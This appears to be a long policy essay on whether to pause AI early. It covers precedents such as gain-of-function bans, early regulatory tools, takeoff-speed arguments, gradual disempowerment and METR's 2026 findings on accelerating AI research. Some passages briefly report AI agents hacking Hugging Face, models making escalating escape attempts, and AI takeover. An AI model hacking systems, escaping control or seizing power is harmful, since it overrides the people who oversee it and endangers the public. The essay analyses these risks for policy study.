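The last case has changed since Barnett wrote. Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump freezes funding for virus research blamed for starting COVID-19 pandemic*, the first pause ended after officials developed a framework for deciding what to fund. The second was also meant to be temporary, and Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) quotes the White House as saying it would last "until a safer,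 more enforceable, and transparent policy" was ready. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed its deadline for the new policy. The policy arrived in July 2026, almost fifteen months after the order, and NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as "banning federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research".

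This supports Barnett's fear that a temporary halt can turn into a ban. But the ban covers only federal money, and a later president could withdraw it without a vote in Congress. The government has changed its position four times in twelve years, so the policy looks more unstable than permanent.

Two of the cases in which an early rule became permanent are also less clear than they seem. The 1958 halt to nuclear testing collapsed before the treaty was signed, and the treaty still allowed underground tests, which the United States continued until 1992. Germany first decided to give up nuclear power around 2000, and Angela Merkel's government had postponed the closures only months before the Fukushima accident. The three-month halt therefore returned Germany to an older policy that already had many supporters.

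The halts that ended quickly had conditions a committee could meet, such as writing safety rules, and the people affected badly wanted to resume. The halts that lasted had organised supporters who wanted the activity to stop for good. In an AI pause, some of the world's richest companies would press to restart, while many voters who dislike AI for its effect on jobs or electricity bills would be happy if they never did. Even some supporters of a global pause expect it to last until there is worldwide agreement to lift it, which would be much harder to get than a committee report.

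The closest AI example, the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, ended within three weeks. While they were in force, a commenter on *AI pause the case for ASAP* predicted that campaigners would next demand a halt to development and eventually try to make it permanent. The controls may not show how long such a halt would last, because halting all development would create more supporters as well as more opponents.

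### Whether a long delay is irreversible

In November 2026 Grace called the risk of an extremely long stop low, and compared people who worry about it to someone on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. Grace also thinks these people trust themselves too much and later generations too little. Grace argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people in 2050 can decide to build it, so it makes little sense to accept a huge risk now to decide for them.

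American nuclear power partly supports this. Congress passed a law in 2024 to speed up reactor licensing, and owners have been working to reopen closed plants, so Americans did not forget what nuclear power was for. But the recovery took more than thirty years, and builders lost much of their expertise in the meantime. wolajacy expects investors to be just as hard to win back after an AI pause, citing how easily the recent crisis over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, frightened the markets.

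Grace and Barnett disagree less than they appear to, because both could be right about the same pause. If a ban had no end date and lasted fifteen years, Barnett would count it as indefinite, but Grace might not call it extremely long.

Fifteen years of delay cannot be made up for people who die in that time of diseases that AI would have cured. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to about 150 million deaths that AI would have prevented, or roughly 2% of the people now alive. Even with no weight on future generations, the delay would save more lives than it loses if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 2 percentage points. If AI would prevent fewer deaths, a smaller reduction would be enough.

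For humanity as a whole, a delay is recoverable as long as people survive it and can still build AI afterwards. Suppose AI would remove other dangers, such as nuclear war, that together have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year. A ten-year delay then adds about 1 percentage point to the risk that civilisation ends, and a hundred-year delay adds nearly 10. A ten-year delay is therefore easy to justify if it makes AI much safer, but a hundred-year delay would need a far larger benefit to justify it.

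Most of the harm from a long delay is direct harm, *c* in the decision model, and does not stop anyone from acting against dangerous AI later. The delay would add to *b* if the ban kept safety researchers from studying powerful models, or if the system built to enforce it became dangerous. The extreme case is a stable world government that comes to prefer a future without AI, which even Barnett does not find particularly plausible. Lasting damage to safety from an early rule is more likely to come from a misguided law that lets development continue.

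### Powers prepared in advance

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose "radical optionality" as a way to start early without committing to such a law. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the information, staff and legal powers to regulate well if they have to. "Radical" refers to the budget. Because the stakes are so high, Winter and Bullock would accept a 95% chance that the money spent on a measure is wasted, as long as the measure does not slow innovation.

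One proposal would first require companies to publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details to the government in private, so that officials have practice handling such information before an emergency. The Biden administration had proposed a reporting rule that, according to the same source, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea. But the rule depended on an executive order, and the government dropped it after President Trump revoked the order. Early measures that are easy to reverse may therefore not be in place when they are needed.

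Whistleblower protection lets employees disclose what companies leave out of their reports. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves managing catastrophic risks, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may not be protected. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to the right agency, even if the company has broken no law. Such a law still fails if no one at the company sees the danger, or if the agency that receives the warning cannot tell whether it is serious.

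Governments therefore need people who can test models themselves. Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, more money and a permanent legal basis. Its British counterpart has about ten times as much funding. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. Private salaries can be many times higher than public ones, so an agency may exist for years without the staff to do its work.

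Definitions that can be updated help keep rules from going out of date. SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would have gone out of date. Within months of the bill's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, California would have needed to pass another law to change the threshold, while an agency could have updated its own definition much faster.

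But officials can use flexible definitions to expand a rule. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the biologists' federation FASEB explains that the new virus policy replaced rules based on a limited list of pathogens with a test of what the research might lead to. The test may catch dangerous work the list missed, but it also gives officials more freedom to decide what the ban covers.

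The programme's biggest gap is that it deliberately leaves out broader emergency powers. Winter and Bullock omit them because a government could abuse them, and they think the Department of War has already misused such powers in its dispute with Anthropic. Under their measures, a government might learn that a model is dangerous but have no clear legal right to stop the company. It would then have to pass a law quickly or stretch an old one, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic. A reader of the newsletter AI Frontiers said that once the powers exist, the hardest part is deciding when to use them.

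### Commitments triggered by capabilities

An *if-then commitment* is meant to settle that question beforehand. A company names an ability that would make a model dangerous and says what it will do if tests show that a model has it. Google DeepMind's first framework, for example, listed the ability to fully automate simple cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. If the ability never appears, the commitment requires little more than testing.

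Karnofsky (2024), who is married to Anthropic's president, argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them with experience, as they do with products. He warns that waiting for mature methods could take decades. He concedes that governments can't easily do the same, because every change to a law starts a new political fight, and even giving an agency power over AI is hard to undo. He suggests that laws require companies to have audited safety practices but let the companies decide the details, and that agencies begin by publishing advice and gain or lose powers later.

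These commitments have had some effect. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter security and stronger filters because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. This was far short of a halt, but Anthropic acted before anyone had proved the danger.

A company's commitment to act when a model gains a dangerous ability can fail because tests miss the ability or because the company has defined it too vaguely for anyone to tell when a model has it. The company can also change the commitment just when it becomes burdensome. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A law could prevent such changes, but it would also make a badly chosen trigger hard to correct.

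Triggers also do not remove the choice between acting too early and too late. A company that reacts to the first hint of danger will often hold back harmless models, while one that waits for proof may react after the model has escaped. To set a trigger, the company has to guess how much evidence to require instead of guessing a date. That is usually an improvement because the company does not have to predict when dangerous AI will arrive, though it still has to recognise dangerous AI when it does.

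### Laws with expiry dates

When a law has an expiry date, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win a vote to repeal it. The American ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons", passed in 1994, ended after ten years because Congress did not renew it.

Legislators may also renew a law out of habit. Congress set sixteen surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire after about four years, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. Since 2015, it has blocked American trials that would create babies with edited genes, using a one-year clause in spending bills that it keeps renewing.

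A good law can also expire when people need it most. Suppose Congress is so divided that it has only a 30% chance of passing anything about AI, even to correct an obvious mistake. A permanent law that turns out to be harmful then has a 70% chance of surviving, and a temporary law that turns out to be vital has the same chance of lapsing. Because deadlock is equally likely to block either correction, the choice depends on which mistake is more likely and how much harm it would do. A ban on open-source models could be badly wrong, so it should probably expire. A duty to report safety tests should probably be permanent, because it does little harm even if it proves useless, and losing it a year before a catastrophe could be disastrous.

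An expiry date also has to come soon enough. The block on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would, in its final version, have lasted five years. Winter and Bullock thought Congress would be unlikely to reverse it early or to pass any substantial AI law of its own soon after passing it. If dangerous AI arrives in 2029, a ban that runs until 2030 would block state laws at that point just as a permanent ban would.

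## Whether the premise holds if AI advances slowly

A safety campaign that starts after dangerous AI arrives is useless if the AI arrives all at once, but if AI becomes dangerous over several years, the same campaign might miss the first disasters and still help prevent the last one. A slow advance therefore weakens the premise that acting too late is harder to recover from than acting too early, but how much depends on what people do with the extra time.

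### Slow takeoff and long timelines

A timeline is an estimate of when AI of a given power will exist, while takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A short timeline with a slow takeoff could mean that AI matches people in 2028 and takes ten more years to far surpass them. A long timeline with a fast takeoff could mean that it matches them in 2060 and far surpasses them within a month. In the decision model, a longer timeline lowers *p*, the chance that the danger comes soon, while a slower takeoff raises *s*, the share of a pivot's benefit that remains if the pivot comes late.

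Researchers have used "slow" in different ways. According to AI Impacts, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At its usual growth rate of about 3% a year, world output takes more than 20 years to double. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19% a year.

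A takeoff can pass this test and still feel very fast. The LessWrong discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace people in any job and its output triples every year. AI output could then go from about 1% of human output to 100% in four years, and to 300% a year later. With ordinary growth in what people produce, total output would double during the four years and again during the fifth, so the takeoff would count as slow. If a government started on a law at the beginning of this period and needed six years to pass it, the law would come after all of this growth.

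Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the world before anyone built a system that could take it over. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. Slow takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore means that large effects come earlier, not that a quiet decade comes first. He also warned that the process would take only a few years and that people could easily fail if unprepared. Daniel Kokotajlo has objected to measuring takeoff by economic output, because the point of no return could come before growth speeds up. For planning, it is simpler to classify takeoffs by how long they last, with slow ones taking years or more and fast ones taking months or less.

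### How a slow takeoff changes the calculation

If AI advances slowly, the damage comes in stages. An AI that is slightly better than people at hacking might shut down a hospital network, but it could not defeat every government at once, so a country with no AI rules could still write some afterwards. Early failures would also be a warning of worse ones. By the time the danger was close, more people would be working on it, and they would have nearly dangerous systems to study and AI to help them.

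All of this raises *s*. If the wasted resources are negligible, the condition for acting now from the decision model becomes

*p* > *b* / (1 − *s* + *b*),

where *b* is the share of a later pivot's effect that a premature one destroys. The table shows how likely near danger has to be before acting now is the better choice.

| Share of the benefit a late pivot keeps (*s*) | *b* = 0.05 | *b* = 0.10 | *b* = 0.25 |
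|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 33% | 56% |

These differences can reverse a decision. Suppose *b* is 0.25 and an organisation puts the chance of near danger at 40%. It should act now if a late pivot would keep half its effect, but wait if it would keep four fifths.

A slow takeoff is a reason to wait only because early action can do harm. But a slow takeoff may also give people more time to repair early mistakes, which lowers *b*. If *s* rises from 0 to 0.8 while *b* falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the threshold stays at 20%.

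### Whether people act on warnings

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that nothing short of AGI itself would work as a fire alarm for AGI. He based this on a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke slowly filled a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only three of eight groups of three did. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. Yudkowsky thought the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected every sign of AGI to remain open to dispute, so that acting on it would always feel premature.

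He also did not trust experts to foresee it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but the brothers flew two years later.

People do sometimes act on disputed evidence. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer while scientists still disagreed about what had caused the hole over Antarctica. But companies could replace those chemicals fairly cheaply, and nobody has a cheap replacement for more powerful AI.

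Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give further reasons for doubt on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a particular wire and a leaking coolant line. By contrast, when an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect each escape attempt to be only slightly more competent than the last, so people will be used to such attempts by the time one succeeds. People could also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

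In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described the world's response to earlier warning signs as "a collective shrug". The response in 2026 was much stronger. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, METR investigated how the AI agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. This was closer to an air-crash investigation than to the retraining that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Company leaders called for a slower pace, and six companies signed the White House accord.

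Even so, part of their prediction was right. The accord addresses the problems the incident exposed, such as hacking and poor monitoring, but governments have not yet acted on the larger danger Dario Amodei saw in the incident.

Yudkowsky and Soares also note that Covid-19 did not lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak. The United States did not ban federal funding for such dangerous research until more than six years after the pandemic began. A response that takes six years can still be useful if AI takeoff lasts fifteen years, but not if it lasts two.

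### Losing influence without a last chance

Damage that comes in stages may be hard to recover from if every stage looks tolerable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people could lose influence even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. Once AI can do the work and supply the revenue more cheaply, these institutions have less reason to serve people. Losing influence in one area then leads to losing it in others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for favourable laws, and AI-made articles and videos can persuade voters to accept them. A country that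 keeps people in charge of everything may fall behind one that doesn't, so each country has a reason to hand more control to AI.

Suppose people lose 10% of their remaining influence every year and need at least half of what they started with to reverse the trend. They pass the point of no return in the seventh year, when their influence falls from 53% to 48% of its original level. That year would feel much like the one before, so someone waiting for a clear sign to act would never get one.

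Even if people keep their votes and can live on the profits of AI companies they own, they may lose influence, because votes and property depend on courts, police and officials, and AI may be doing much of that work too. Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison, since a government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' taxes, and many such governments are undemocratic. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969. If the comparison holds, people can keep their influence, but they need strong institutions before AI becomes a major source of revenue.

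Nobody has seen AI cause gradual disempowerment, so the case for it rests on reasoning and on comparisons like this one. If that case is right, people in a slow takeoff could recover from a late pivot for several years, then lose that ability without anyone noticing. In the example, a campaign that began two years late would still have 81% of people's original influence to work with, while one that began eight years late would have too little.

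### When safety costs most

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt uses the term "safety tax" for the extra investment developers must make to keep a technology safe. He thinks the tax for AI will rise and then fall as systems become more capable. It should be low for early AGI, because a system about as clever as a person would struggle to build an independent source of power or run its own leading laboratory. It should also be low for a very advanced superintelligence, because researchers would by then have learned reliable ways to build one. He expects the tax to peak in between, with mildly or moderately superintelligent systems, because these would be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and researchers would have little experience of controlling them.

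AI might also speed up capabilities research much more than safety research during that period, because a system's capabilities are easier to score than its safety. Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident in any of this.

If he is right, someone who changes course late in a slow takeoff could still be in time for the most dangerous part. He would like more political work now on agreements that would let developers make large sacrifices for safety later. But he doesn't think safety work on early AGI can wait, since early AGI is the first system that carries a serious risk.

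A slow takeoff has a drawback, though, because the period when safety work takes the most effort lasts longer. Suppose a careful company puts 30% of its effort into safety during this period, its rival puts in none, and the careful company's progress slows in proportion. It would end up about four weeks behind if the period lasted three months, which it may be able to tolerate, but more than 14 months behind if the period lasted four years. It could hardly sustain that much safety work for that long unless its rivals had to do the same, and an agreement that binds rivals in several countries can take years to negotiate.

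A reader of Christiano's essay suggested that in a fast takeoff, a safe AI might only have to stop people from building a dangerous one, whereas in a slow takeoff it might have to compete with dangerous systems already in use. Christiano agreed that neither speed is easier in every way and that some plans work only at one speed.

### Early mistakes in a slow takeoff

A slow takeoff gives people more time to forgive a false alarm. Suppose again that a group needs six years to win back legislators' trust. If a fast takeoff begins and ends in the fourth year, it is over before the group regains that trust. If a slow takeoff begins in the fourth year and lasts five, the group can work with legislators again for the last three. Moderates who left because the danger seemed imaginary might also return sooner if weaker AI systems were causing visible harm.

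Money is harder to recover. In the earlier example, a fund starts at 100. If it spends 30% of its balance each year, it has 29 left when the takeoff begins after four years and 6 when the takeoff ends after nine. If it spends 10% a year, it has 80 and 60 at those same points. In a fast takeoff, the quick spender might have been right, since money left over at the end would be useless. In a slow takeoff, the funder has to pay for work at the beginning and again at the peak.

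Bad laws may outlast even a slow takeoff. Five extra years would not make repeal likely, given how long the policies in Zach Freitas-Groff's study lasted.

For most organisations, slow AI progress probably lowers *b* overall, because trust can recover by itself and a funder can choose to spend less. Both late and early errors then do less damage, so the effect on late errors seems to weaken the asymmetry premise while the effect on early errors seems to strengthen it.

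### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about the present speed of AI progress comes from inside one company. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on unreleased models, training and staffing. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

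According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's version of a broad capability index puts the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

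A single doubling of the pace of AI progress is compatible with a slow takeoff. The takeoff is fast only if each speedup leads to further speedups. Suppose that going from human-level AI to something far beyond it takes as much progress as Anthropic used to make in five years. At twice the old pace, that would take two and a half years. If the pace then doubled again every year, it would take 21 months, and if it doubled every three months, it would take about ten months.

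Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but has moved only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. He thinks continued acceleration "could still go either way". Progress would keep accelerating if better AI did enough extra research to produce still better AI, even with a fixed amount of computing power. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a shortage could limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

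Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, is more alarmed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to double the overall pace:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. Growth in computing power has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
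2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labour needed by now may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave an earlier figure of eight times as much code per engineer, which is weaker evidence because Anthropic thinks it overstates the gain in productivity. If the acceleration compounds, the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, though Cotra calls this extrapolation naive.

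For the same reason, AI can give only limited help to safety researchers who start late. If their work also depends equally on labour and computing power, ten times the labour with the same computing power produces only about 3.2 times as much research. More computing power would help, but outsiders do not know how much goes to safety research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check before METR reached any conclusion.

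### A warning that people read differently

METR's findings are a warning, but METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. In a slow takeoff, then, the warnings may come in time but reach only a few people at the companies.

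Those people may not agree on what they are seeing either. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August estimated that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. In a private version, the company thought it might already have reached double, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic stated in a later securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has. Anthropic defined this threshold in advance, but people still disagree about whether it has been crossed, much as Yudkowsky predicted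 in 2017.

Outside the company, opinions differ even more. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano, long the best-known proponent of a slow takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

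Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disagrees, using data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap is growing. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on benchmarks, and METR's main measurement is also a benchmark index. It is a weaker objection to the finding that research has sped up, because AI can save researchers a lot of time on short tasks. Better tests may not settle the matter soon, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

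The evidence from late 2026 favours short timelines fairly strongly and a fast takeoff only slightly. World output would still have to double over four years before a takeoff could count as slow by Christiano's test, so a takeoff that ended in 2028 could hardly qualify. Short timelines also make takeoff speed matter less to the decision. Someone who puts the chance of near danger at 60% should act now even if *b* is 0.25 and a late pivot would keep four fifths of its effect. Someone who agrees with Naam and puts that chance at 10% should wait at the same *b*, even if a late pivot would achieve nothing.
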